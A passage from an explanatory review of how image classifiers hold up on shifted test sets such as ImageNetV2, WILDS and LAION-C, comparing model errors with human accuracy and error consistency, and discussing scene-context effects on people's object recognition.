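| Test set | CLIP, unadapted | CLIP, best adaptation |
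|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (original) | 66.7% | 71.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.9% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.9% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1% | 52.1% |
| ImageNet-C (average) | 25.5% | 30.9% |

The best current models are much larger and probably score higher, so the table is more useful for comparing the test sets than for judging the state of the art. There has been clear progress on ImageNet-R. In 2020 the best model without extra training data reached 57.8%. No adaptation method was best on every test set, and the one that helped most on ImageNet-C had almost no effect on ImageNetV2.

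ImageNet-A contains only labelled pictures from Flickr and other sites that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so that network scores zero by construction. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that models weaker than ResNet-50 also did little better than chance on the set. Among stronger models, however, every extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Many of the pictures were therefore hard for one generation of models but not for the next. If a model's mistakes are collected to identify pictures that should go to a person, the collection is likely to go out of date when the model is replaced.

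WILDS is a collection of ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. Its satellite training images date from 2002 to 2013, and the test images from 2016 to 2018. Other datasets include tissue slides from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different cameras. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), even methods that had done very well on artificial shifts still had large losses in performance on WILDS.

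### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues noticed that the models kept almost the same order on ImageNetV2. A straight line predicted the new scores closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

To test how general this was, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, including some that were not neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted pictures against its accuracy on ordinary ones. After a transformation that stretches both ends of the percentage scale, most of the plots were close to straight lines. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on the WILDS satellite pictures. Training for longer, on more pictures from the same source or with different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. This pattern is far more regular than the bound of Ben-David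 and colleagues would suggest.

Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Every picture has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill, s. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A new test set changes μ and σ but not s. If only the mean changes, every classifier moves by the same amount on the transformed scale. A move of 0.3, for example, takes a classifier from 95% to 91%, another from 80% to 71%, and a third from 50% to 38%. The better classifiers lose fewer points, as they did on ImageNetV2.

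The team did not present this as the true explanation. It assumes that each picture has a single level of difficulty, the same for everyone. If that were true of people, they would be less able to help, because the pictures a good classifier gets wrong would tend to be hard for them too. But people apparently don't share the classifiers' scale of difficulty. In a small experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, Recht and colleagues found no significant difference in people's average accuracy between the original and new pictures that were hardest for models.

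### Effective robustness

If better models do better everywhere, a high score on shifted pictures may show only that a model is good in general. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, to 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training and measured how far other models were above it:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

The small CLIP model scores 66.7% on the original test set. The straight line for ImageNetV2, which is close enough to β here, therefore predicts 1.11 × 66.7 − 20.2 = 53.8% on ImageNetV2. The model actually scores 60.9%, so its effective robustness is about 7 points. VGG-19, an ordinary network, scores 74.2% on the original test set. The line predicts 62.2% on ImageNetV2 and it scores 61.9%, so its effective robustness is −0.3 points. CLIP is 7.5 points behind VGG-19 on the original test set but only one point behind on ImageNetV2.

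As the example shows, a model can have high effective robustness and still be the worse choice. Taori and colleagues found a starker case with networks trained to withstand tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors. These networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on neighbouring frames of video, but those built on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

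In 2020 hardly any technique produced effective robustness on natural pictures. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that methods that worked against artificial noise and blur brought little or no benefit on ImageNetV2. Training on far more data sometimes helped, by about two points among the most accurate models, but a network trained on 300 million pictures had slightly negative effective robustness. Shrinking ImageNet's training set by a factor of up to 32 left effective robustness unchanged, so any improvement must come from something other than more pictures of the same kind.

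### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On the WILDS tissue slides, models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance on this two-class task, to 95% at a new one. The line also did not hold for some artificial changes, including one common type of noise. Similarly, the ordinary accuracy of D'Amour and colleagues' retrained ResNet-50s barely predicted their accuracy on pixelated pictures.

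A strong enough shortcut ought to reverse the slope of the line. In the cow and camel example, the background rule did better than the object rule on the ordinary test and much worse in use. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the straight lines to the choice of test sets rather than to the rarity of such shortcuts in practice. It derives the conditions under which a shift would expose a harmful shortcut and concludes that most popular test sets do not meet them. For example, a test set of cows on various kinds of grass would produce a straight line without testing whether the classifiers recognise cows on sand.

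*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports reversed lines, where models that do better on familiar images do worse on unfamiliar ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) finds that this can arise when a shortcut is available, some training labels are wrong, and the network trains long enough to fit those wrong labels too. With satellite pictures, the normal line returned if the labels were clean or training stopped early. A plausible reason is that nothing about the object supports a wrong label, so a network that fits one has to rely on incidental details.

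Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched for groups of test pictures on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse, even though the test set as a whole seemed to show the opposite trend. In the wildlife photographs of Beery and colleagues, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on pictures from the unfamiliar camera was 0.89 overall, but −0.77 for a group of up to 1,000 of those pictures, about 16%. That group included bobcats partly hidden or photographed in infrared, whereas the rest looked more like the training pictures, with the animal centred and in daylight.

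Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new pictures belong to such a group. An old model gets 70% of the other 800 right and 50% of the group, for a total of 66%. Its replacement gets 85% and 35%, for a total of 75%. A person who recognises 90% of the pictures in the group gets at least 80 right that the old model got wrong, and at least 110 right that the new model got wrong. The person's help is therefore more useful on those pictures with the new model, even though that model is more accurate overall.

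A search through thousands of pictures could find, by chance, a group on which accuracy falls as ordinary accuracy rises, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each group on models that had played no part in the search. Random groups of the same size kept the positive correlation, and the pictures misclassified most often showed almost no correlation. With a correlation of −0.3 as the threshold, the group they found made up 6% of a set of sketches and about three quarters of a set of chest X-rays. The X-ray figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a correlation gives the direction of a trend but not its size. Accuracy over all the X-rays rose with ordinary accuracy, so any fall on three quarters of them must have been less than about a third of the rise on the rest.

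### Shifts of graded strength

Most of these sets show a change at only one strength. Every picture in ImageNet-Sketch, for example, is fully a sketch. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of ImageNet's classes and then applied 14 changes of style or weather, each at five strengths. Snow, for instance, might range from a few flakes to enough to almost bury the object. They tested more than 40 classifiers and found that the ranking depended on both the type of change and its strength, so the best model in light snow may not be the best in heavy snow.

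They also recorded each picture's failure point, which is the lowest strength of change at which a given classifier gets it wrong. Failure points are more useful than an average for deciding when to involve a person, because they could support a rule such as checking a camera's pictures by hand after heavy snow. The rule would still need testing on real photographs, since the generated ones differ from them. A ResNet-50 got only 74% of the generated pictures right before any change. Strong changes sometimes destroyed the object, and the automatic filter for such pictures caught 88% of them. The rest would count as mistakes by the classifier, although a person could not have recognised the object either.

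### Methods built for shift

Researchers in the large field of domain generalisation try to train models that cope with new sources of pictures. A typical experiment uses PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of object shown as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three styles and test it on the fourth. Many methods look for features that relate to the label in the same way in every training source, in the hope that the relation will also hold in a new one.

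In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, which compared methods for training classifiers to handle unfamiliar images on the same tests under the same rules. Plain training, which pools the training images and minimises the average loss, did as well or better. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent testing. In 2025 Salaudeen and colleagues cited several studies suggesting that no method consistently beats plain training on DomainBed and WILDS.

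Some newer methods do better on particular sets. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares ten methods on PACS, and these are the results for plain training, for a well-known older method, and for the method with the highest average:

| Style left out of training | Plain training | IRM | GMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 86.2% | 83.0% | 89.9% |
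| Cartoon | 76.0% | 74.5% | 83.7% |
| Photo | 95.9% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| Sketch | 77.1% | 71.1% | 76.7% |
| Average | 83.8% | 81.1% | 87.3% |

IRM, which searches for stable relations between features and labels, does worse than plain training on every style. With only three sources to compare, many unreliable features can look stable. GMoE gains 3.5 points on average but nothing on sketches. Its gain doesn't come from the training rule alone, because it also changes the network to divide the work among several specialised parts.

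### CLIP and the pictures it had already seen

By 2021, special training methods had achieved little, and more data from the same source had not helped either. CLIP did much better, and even its small version had 7 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, more than three times the best result from the large-data models a year earlier. But CLIP learned from a web crawl, whose images resemble ImageNet's less than those models' training images did, and a test set of sketches is unfamiliar only to a model that has seen few sketches. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the standard domain generalization tests have become too easy for large models, possibly because the models have seen similar images in training.

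Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the suspicion with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. They found near-copies of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's pictures in LAION, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in the collection, and 35% of those that had nothing similar in it.

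To remove this advantage, they found the picture in ImageNet's training set most similar to each test picture, then deleted every LAION picture that resembled the test picture more closely. Combining the deletions for six test sets removed about 12 million of 200 million pictures. When they retrained CLIP on such pruned collections, it lost accuracy on some of the test sets, but its overall performance stayed high, so close resemblance to the test pictures could not explain most of its success.

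A year later, some of the same researchers qualified that conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that deleting lookalikes of particular test sketches leaves all the other sketches in the collection. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, as renditions such as drawings and paintings, or as ambiguous, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. Renditions still made up between 6% and 12% of the pruned collection, or 12 to 22 million pictures, compared with perhaps 5,000 to 15,000 in ImageNet's training set. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural pictures only, it did markedly worse on renditions.

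Together, the two experiments show that CLIP needs sketches in its training data, but not the particular sketches it is tested on. Its gains are real for kinds of picture that are common on the web, but they are a poor guide to how it would do on kinds that are rare there. For this reason, LAION-C, a test from 2025, uses distortions that web collections seldom contain.

The 2023 result also suggests that comparing each new picture with the training set could identify doubtful pictures in advance, so that the unfamiliar ones can be sent to a person. This would be a weak filter, since the model was still wrong on 31% of the duplicated sketches and right on 35% of the unfamiliar ones. It would also require access to the training pictures, which most developers of leading models do not provide.

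### Wrong labels as a rival explanation

All of these comparisons assume that the labels are correct, although Kisel and colleagues rejected about 14% of the ImageNet labels they re-examined. Bad labels probably don't explain most of the drop in scores on ImageNetV2. Its creators removed mislabelled pictures by hand, and Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues relabelled both the old and new sets in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, allowing several labels per picture. With the new labels, people's lead over the best model of 2020 on object classes grew from 4% on the old set to 11% on the new one.

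Wrong labels are a more serious problem for comparisons between types of model. Relabelling cut GPT-4o's gap behind the supervised EVA-02 from 13.7 points to 7.7, and raised the largest CLIP-style model's score by 3 points. If correct labels also raised the small CLIP model's score on the original ImageNet by 3 points, the line would predict a score 3.3 points higher on ImageNetV2, and the model's effective robustness would fall from 7 points to less than 4. Relabelling ImageNetV2 would probably raise the model's score there too, so the fall may be smaller.

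Relabelling hardly changed EVA-02's average accuracy, but it changed whether EVA-02 was counted as right on more than one picture in nine. The model was right under both sets of labels on 84.4% of the pictures, only under the old labels on 5.8%, and only under the new labels on 5.7%. GPT-4o was wrong on 23.6% of the pictures according to the old labels, but about two fifths of those answers were correct according to the new ones, so a person asked to take over those cases would have had nothing to correct.

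The new scoring is lenient in some respects. Any of a picture's labels counts as right, as does every answer for the 4.3% of pictures that show none of the classes. The annotators also saw the top 20 suggestions from existing models while labelling, which may have drawn them towards the models' answers. But the new labels still contain errors that count against GPT-4o. Kisel and colleagues had annotators re-examine pictures where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, showing them several candidate answers without naming the source. In about half of the disputed single-label cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

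## Laboratory comparisons of people and models on the same images

When a model does worse on new pictures, people may do worse on them too. To find out, researchers give people and models the same pictures and the same list of labels to choose from. In 2018 people were more accurate on most kinds of distortion. By 2025 the best models equalled or beat them on many of these, but people and models still often misclassified different pictures.

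### An early human lead

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) altered photographs in twelve ways, such as by blurring them, rotating them or adding noise, and collected 82,880 answers from people. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and then a patterned mask replaced it to limit how long the brain could keep processing it. The person chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. For three networks trained on ImageNet, the team added up the probabilities of the ImageNet classes in each category and took the category with the largest total as the network's answer.

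People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were more accurate with nearly all the other distortions, and the difference was large for blur, rotation and random noise. As the distortions grew stronger, the networks' answers became concentrated in a few categories. ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture with strong noise. An operator could notice a failure like that without any correct labels, by counting how often each answer appears.

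The team then trained new networks on distorted pictures. The table shows the accuracy of three of them with two kinds of noise; guessing would give about 6%. Uniform noise changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

| | Undistorted | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on undistorted pictures | 96.7% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
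| Network trained on uniform noise | 8.1% | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Network trained on salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4% | 10.2% | 79.4% |
| People | 88.5% | 45.6% | not tested |

Each network either beat people by a wide margin or did very well on the kind of picture it was trained on, but was close to guessing on the others. Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Two networks trained on eight kinds of picture, including one of the two kinds of noise, were still only 11% and 14% accurate on the other kind of noise. A developer who knows which distortion to expect can therefore train a network to beat people on it, but nobody can train a network on every possible distortion.

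### Ordinary photographs and unhurried people

People also handled the change from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 better than models did, though it involves no artificial distortion. Shankar and colleagues tested five people on 1,000 photographs from each set, using labels that allowed several correct answers per picture. The five were the researchers themselves, who had spent about two months learning to distinguish the 1,000 classes and had written a guide to 431 of them. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 example pictures of each class. They took a median of 26 seconds per picture.

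ResNet-50 scored 8.4 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and the best model tested scored 5.9 points lower, while each of the five people's scores changed by less than one point. The best model outscored the least accurate person on ImageNet, 95.5% to 91.9%, but fell behind that person on ImageNetV2, 89.6% to 91.1%.

Three of the five had helped to label these pictures but then avoided them for six months. The other two had never seen them, and their scores were just as stable, so memory probably doesn't explain the result. A more serious concern is that all five reviewed the labels after the test. They did so without seeing their own answers, and with models' answers mixed in, but the final labels may still reflect their shared understanding of the classes.

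All 72 models in the study misclassified the same 27 of the 2,000 pictures, 19 of which showed objects, such as a cup and a nail. All five people misclassified the same 10 pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. Only two pictures were in both groups, so at least one person recognised each of the other 25 that the models missed, and at least one model recognised each of the other eight that the people missed.

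The gap between one person and one model on individual pictures can be much larger. On the 714 ImageNetV2 pictures that people typically labelled within a minute, the best model was 92.3% accurate and the most accurate person was 99.7% accurate. That person must therefore have been right and the model wrong on at least 7.4% of these pictures, or about 53.

These models date from 2020 or earlier. CLIP, released in 2021, lost much less accuracy on ImageNetV2 than its accuracy on the original ImageNet predicted, so the human advantage on ImageNetV2 is probably smaller now.

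### Larger models catch up

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of distorted pictures. The people gave 85,120 answers, again after seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds.

Two models now had a higher average accuracy than people. One, trained on 14 million pictures, was a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns which to relate to each other. The other, Noisy Student, was trained on 300 million. CLIP's average accuracy was just below that of people. The amount of training data made the largest difference, and some standard networks improved greatly when trained on much more data.

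Models did better than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People still did better on the other five, which were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. In most of these five sets, fine detail is missing or misleading, but a person can still use the overall shape.

### LAION-C

Noise and blur are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web collections, so Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six distortions that are rare on the web:

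- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of a similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- Glitched moves parts of the picture sideways and misaligns its colours.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with patches cut from other photographs.

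The team applied each distortion at five strengths to photographs from 16 broad classes, producing more than 130,000 pictures, and tested 58 vision models. They also tested the chat models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, had another two seconds to choose a class, and could earn a small bonus for accuracy. Each person saw 300 pictures for each of two distortions.

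The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths. The best person and the best model may differ from row to row, and the best model is chosen from those whose scores Li and colleagues list separately.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 42.8% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 45.4% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 65.1% | 78.2% |
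| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 54.2% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 36.5% | 53.4% |

On the first three distortions, the best person and the best model are roughly equal. With 300 pictures, chance can move one person's score by nearly six points in either direction, so the differences in these rows are too small to show which is better. On the other three distortions, the best model leads by 18 to 41 points. GPT-4o beat the average person on four of the six, and newer chat models may do better.

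People were more accurate than every model in one case that the averages do not show, when the vertical lines were at full strength. A large model based on CLIP was right on only 19.4% of these pictures. The same model reached 90.0% after further training on pictures with LAION-C's distortions, so the pictures still contained enough information for a network to classify them. As in 2018, the human advantage could disappear once a developer knew which distortion to expect.

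Some of the models' success may depend on shortcuts. At full strength the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think models identify it partly from the bits of background still visible. This helps with these pictures of ordinary scenes but could mislead a model when an object is in unusual surroundings.

The overall averages also depend on which distortion strengths the team chose. They made the top level of each distortion strong enough that either people or one particular model would fall to chance. Different strengths would change the scores and could change the size of the lead.

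### Measuring whether errors coincide

The size of a case-level gap depends partly on whether the person and the model misclassify the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues measured this in 2021 with error consistency, written κ (kappa):

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share one would expect if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

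c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose that a person and a model are each 90% accurate, and that they are both right or both wrong on 91% of pictures. That sounds like close agreement. But two observers with this accuracy would agree in this sense on 82% of pictures even if their errors were unrelated:

c_exp = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

The table shows what different values of κ would mean for these two observers over 1,000 pictures.

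| κ | Both right | Only the person right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 855 | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| 1 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

At κ = 0.5, the person and the model could each correct 45 of the other's 100 errors, so giving every picture to the person would not improve overall accuracy. When two observers have the same accuracy p, the case-level gap in each direction is p(1 − p)(1 − κ) of all pictures. Two observers with similar accuracy and a low κ could therefore each correct many of the other's errors.

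A person can correctly classify some of the images a model gets wrong, even when the model is more accurate overall. Suppose the model is 95% accurate, the person is 90% accurate, and their error consistency (κ) is 0.3. Out of 1,000 images, the person would be right on about 24 of the 50 the model gets wrong, and the model would be right on about 74 of the 100 the person gets wrong.

These figures show how many errors a person could correct, but not which ones. They also include lucky guesses. People who recognise nothing in a picture and choose at random among 16 categories will still be right about one time in 16, and nobody could rely on those answers in practice.

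In the 2021 study, people shared many more errors with one another than with the models. Noisy Student had the highest accuracy of all but low error consistency with people. CLIP's errors were the closest to people's, and on sketches it shared more errors with people than with standard networks. On the five image sets where people were more accurate than the models, the more accurate models made errors that were more like people's, but this did not hold on the other 12.

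Most of the models also shared errors with each other, even when their designs and training methods were very different. A second model trained on similar data may therefore be a worse check on the first than a person would be. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of one network often give different answers, but the two findings are compatible because two models can share far more errors than chance would produce and still disagree on many pictures.

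On LAION-C, κ between people and models was at most about 0.4, no higher than for older models on older distortions. Models had become much more accurate, but their errors were not noticeably more like people's. However, only one person saw each picture in that study, so it could not measure agreement between people. If two people would also agree only weakly on such difficult pictures, a κ of 0.4 between people and models would be unremarkable.

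### Agreement between people as a ceiling

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for the 2021 distortions in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* They reanalysed the human answers for 65 conditions, each consisting of one distortion at one strength, with four people per condition. They argued that earlier averages had combined mild distortions with ones that left nothing to recognise, and that a given strength of blur has no natural equivalent in noise or contrast.

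Their solution was to grade every condition by how much it lowered human accuracy:

score = (mean logit with the distortion − mean logit without it) / s

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. Here s is the standard deviation of people's logits on undistorted pictures. Suppose people average 95% without a distortion and 80% with it, and s is 0.5. If we treat these averages as typical accuracies, the logits are about 2.94 and 1.39, so the distortion's score is (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5, or about −3.1. Any other distortion with the same score counts as equally hard, even if it looks very different.

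Xu and colleagues clustered the scores into four groups, which they call reference, near, far and extreme. People did no better than guessing in the extreme group, so the researchers left it out when comparing models.

In the near group, people tended to misclassify the same pictures and often chose the same wrong label. Some pictures seem to become ambiguous or misleading after mild distortion. In the far group, errors varied more from person to person. If this pattern holds elsewhere, asking a second person would help more with badly degraded pictures than with slightly degraded ones.

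In both the near and far groups, every model's errors agreed with people's far less than people's errors agreed with each other's. In the near group, the errors of vision-language models and convolutional networks were closer to people's than those of vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate. In the far group, convolutional networks' errors were the least like people's.

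This result is firmer than the raw κ values from LAION-C because it has a human ceiling, but that ceiling is based on only four people per condition. The models were also older ones, including versions of CLIP and the captioning model BLIP, so the study does not show how closely the best chat models of 2026 match human errors.

### Images made to divide models

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports a harsher test of four ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors. Some researchers had hoped this training would also make a classifier's categories more like people's.

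The team made each of the 1,008 test images by choosing two of the classifiers and two classes, such as lion and race car. A search program then adjusted the inputs to an image generator until one classifier gave a high probability to "lion" and the other to "race car". Sixty people chose between each image's two classes without a time limit, with ten people judging each image.

On images designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier predicted an individual person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted that person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on images where all ten people agreed.

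Part of this result follows from the design. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one matched each choice a person made, and the average over all four had to be 50%. But individual classifiers could still have been far from 50%. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of them. None of the four real classifiers stood out in this way.

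The images were built to make models disagree, so they do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other classifiers that the images were not designed to divide, which gives a fairer comparison. On average, these classifiers matched an individual person's choices 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. This gap is substantial but much smaller than the gap for the four targeted classifiers, so much of the disagreement in the main result was specific to those four.

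The images also have no correct label apart from what people see in them, so a low score means that a classifier disagrees with people. On LAION-C, a low score means that it misidentified photographed objects. All 17 classifiers had the same kind of robustness training, so the results may not apply to vision-language models.

### How much longer viewing helps

Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image for only a fifth of a second because standard networks process an image in a single pass, whereas the brain can go back over it. The limit makes sense for comparing mechanisms, but it leads to an underestimate of what a person could contribute in practice, as they acknowledged in 2021. Someone checking images that a classifier is unsure about would normally have more time for each.

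In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured how viewing time affects people's ability to recognise objects. They showed 4,771 pictures from ImageNet and ObjectNet to 2,647 online workers for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and collected 200,382 answers. The workers chose from 50 kinds of household object. The researchers defined a picture's difficulty as the shortest viewing time at which at least half of the people recognised the object.

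In a laboratory version of the experiment, 12 people viewed 200 of the pictures and were nearly 100% accurate when they had 10 seconds to look. Models' accuracy dropped sharply on the pictures that people needed longer to recognise, though it dropped least for vision-language models. A person with a few seconds to look could therefore correct many model errors that a person with only a glimpse would also make. These harder pictures are rare in the usual test sets, so a model's average score mostly reflects its accuracy on easy ones. The results cover models up to 2023, and the drop on hard pictures may be smaller for current models.

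The same pattern appears for objects in unusual poses. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports that people's accuracy on these objects rose from 69.8% at 40 milliseconds of viewing time to 88.4% at 150 milliseconds and 98.9% with unlimited time. Their accuracy on upright objects was already 90.2% at 40 milliseconds. Even when people had so little time that they made many errors, their errors differed from those of the networks.

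Giving people more time does not always let them catch up with the best models. In the LAION-C study people had more than twelve times as long as in the 2021 study, and the best models still beat them easily on three distortions. Li and colleagues did not test longer viewing times. People might recognise more of the glitched pictures after half a minute, but extra time seems less likely to help when stickers cover almost all of an object.

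### Small groups and artificial pictures

Most of these experiments used few people, with five or six in most of the 2018 experiments and about six per distortion in the LAION-C study. Geirhos and colleagues defend this approach, which is common in the study of perception. A few observers who each judge many pictures in a laboratory give precise measurements, and the researchers can control the screen, viewing distance and timing.

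Mayo and colleagues found evidence for this view when they ran their experiment both online and in the laboratory. The results broadly agreed, but when images were shown for 10 seconds, online workers were about 10 percentage points less accurate than people in the laboratory, probably because of distractions. When images were shown for 17 milliseconds, online workers were about twice as accurate, probably because slow monitors left the images visible for too long.

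Testing a few people, however precisely, gives only a rough idea of how much people vary. If six people all beat a model by 30 points, most others probably would too. But when the difference is five points, as on some of LAION-C's distortions, the result could easily depend on who volunteered.

Artificial distortions are a bigger limitation. Few cameras produce mosaics or bent vertical lines, and Taori and colleagues found that methods which helped with artificial noise and blur did little for natural changes. Unusual positions are more realistic, since vehicles overturn and chairs fall over. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (2023), Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on computer-generated pictures of 17 rotated objects. The networks' accuracy was between 14.5 and 45.5 points lower than on upright views. The best network, a version of Noisy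 Student, mistook a tank turned by 90 degrees for a shield.

Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around real objects. The networks scored on average only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, and four networks trained on very large datasets showed almost no drop. This test was probably milder as well as more realistic, because people walking around a chair rarely film it from below. Together, the two tests suggest that how far people outperform the networks depends heavily on how often strange views occur where the classifier is used.

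### What people have seen before

It is also hard to tell whether a picture is equally unfamiliar to a person and a model. A developer can sometimes search a training set for similar pictures, but nobody can search everything a person has seen. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues argued that people had never seen many of the exact distortions in the experiment, so people's success showed a general ability to cope with new distortions. But people have looked through rain, fog and dirty windows for years, which may have helped.

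Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by defining unfamiliarity as how difficult people find a condition. Their scale makes conditions comparable but does not explain why people find one harder than another. People may lack experience with the condition, or the distortion may have destroyed the information they need.

Practice during a test also complicates the comparison. Each person in the LAION-C study saw 300 pictures with the same distortion and could have become better at recognising them, while the ordinary vision models' settings stayed fixed. Li and colleagues used different distortions in the warm-up to keep people from practising in advance, but people could still have learned during the main test.

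Someone deciding whether to send a picture to a person should know whose answers the researchers measured, but does not need to know whether that person's skill comes from general ability or from experience. Students who have never studied infrared photographs may do badly on a half-hidden bobcat that a wildlife biologist would recognise at once, and the biologist may have no advantage over them on a picture covered with stickers.

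## Experiments that put objects in unexpected surroundings

Some experiments leave an object intact and change only its surroundings, to test whether a classifier that labels an image "cow" is responding to the animal or to the grass. People use surroundings too, so any comparison with classifiers has to start with how much an unusual setting reduces human accuracy.

### What surroundings do for people

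Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, showed 96 students line drawings of places such as kitchens and streets. Each student read the name of an object, saw a drawing for 150 milliseconds, and then had to say whether the object had been at a position marked by a dot. In many drawings an object broke a rule about where things belong or how large they are. A fire hydrant might stand in a kitchen, float in the air, sit on a mailbox or be larger than a building. Students missed 45.0% of the objects that broke at least one rule and 24.9% of objects in normal positions. When they found an object that broke a rule, they took 31 milliseconds longer.

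The 20-point difference overstates the effect of an unlikely setting, because many objects broke two or three rules at once. Biederman and colleagues also reported results for each rule, using a measure that allows for people's readiness to say yes:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of "yes" answers when the object was there, F is the share when it was not, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Objects in normal positions had a d′ of 1.70, and objects that were merely unlikely in the scene had a d′ of 1.42. At the study's false-alarm rates, students would find about 76% of the first group and 65% of the second. Detection was much worse for objects of the wrong size, which had a d′ of 0.61.

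Hollingworth and Henderson argued in 1998 that even this measure was biased. *Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) explains that students were more likely to report a sofa that was not there if the scene was a living room than if it was a street. The 1982 analysis averaged these two kinds of false alarm, which made people seem better at detecting objects that suited the scene. When Hollingworth and Henderson separated them, the effect disappeared. *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025) notes that later researchers had difficulty replicating the early results.

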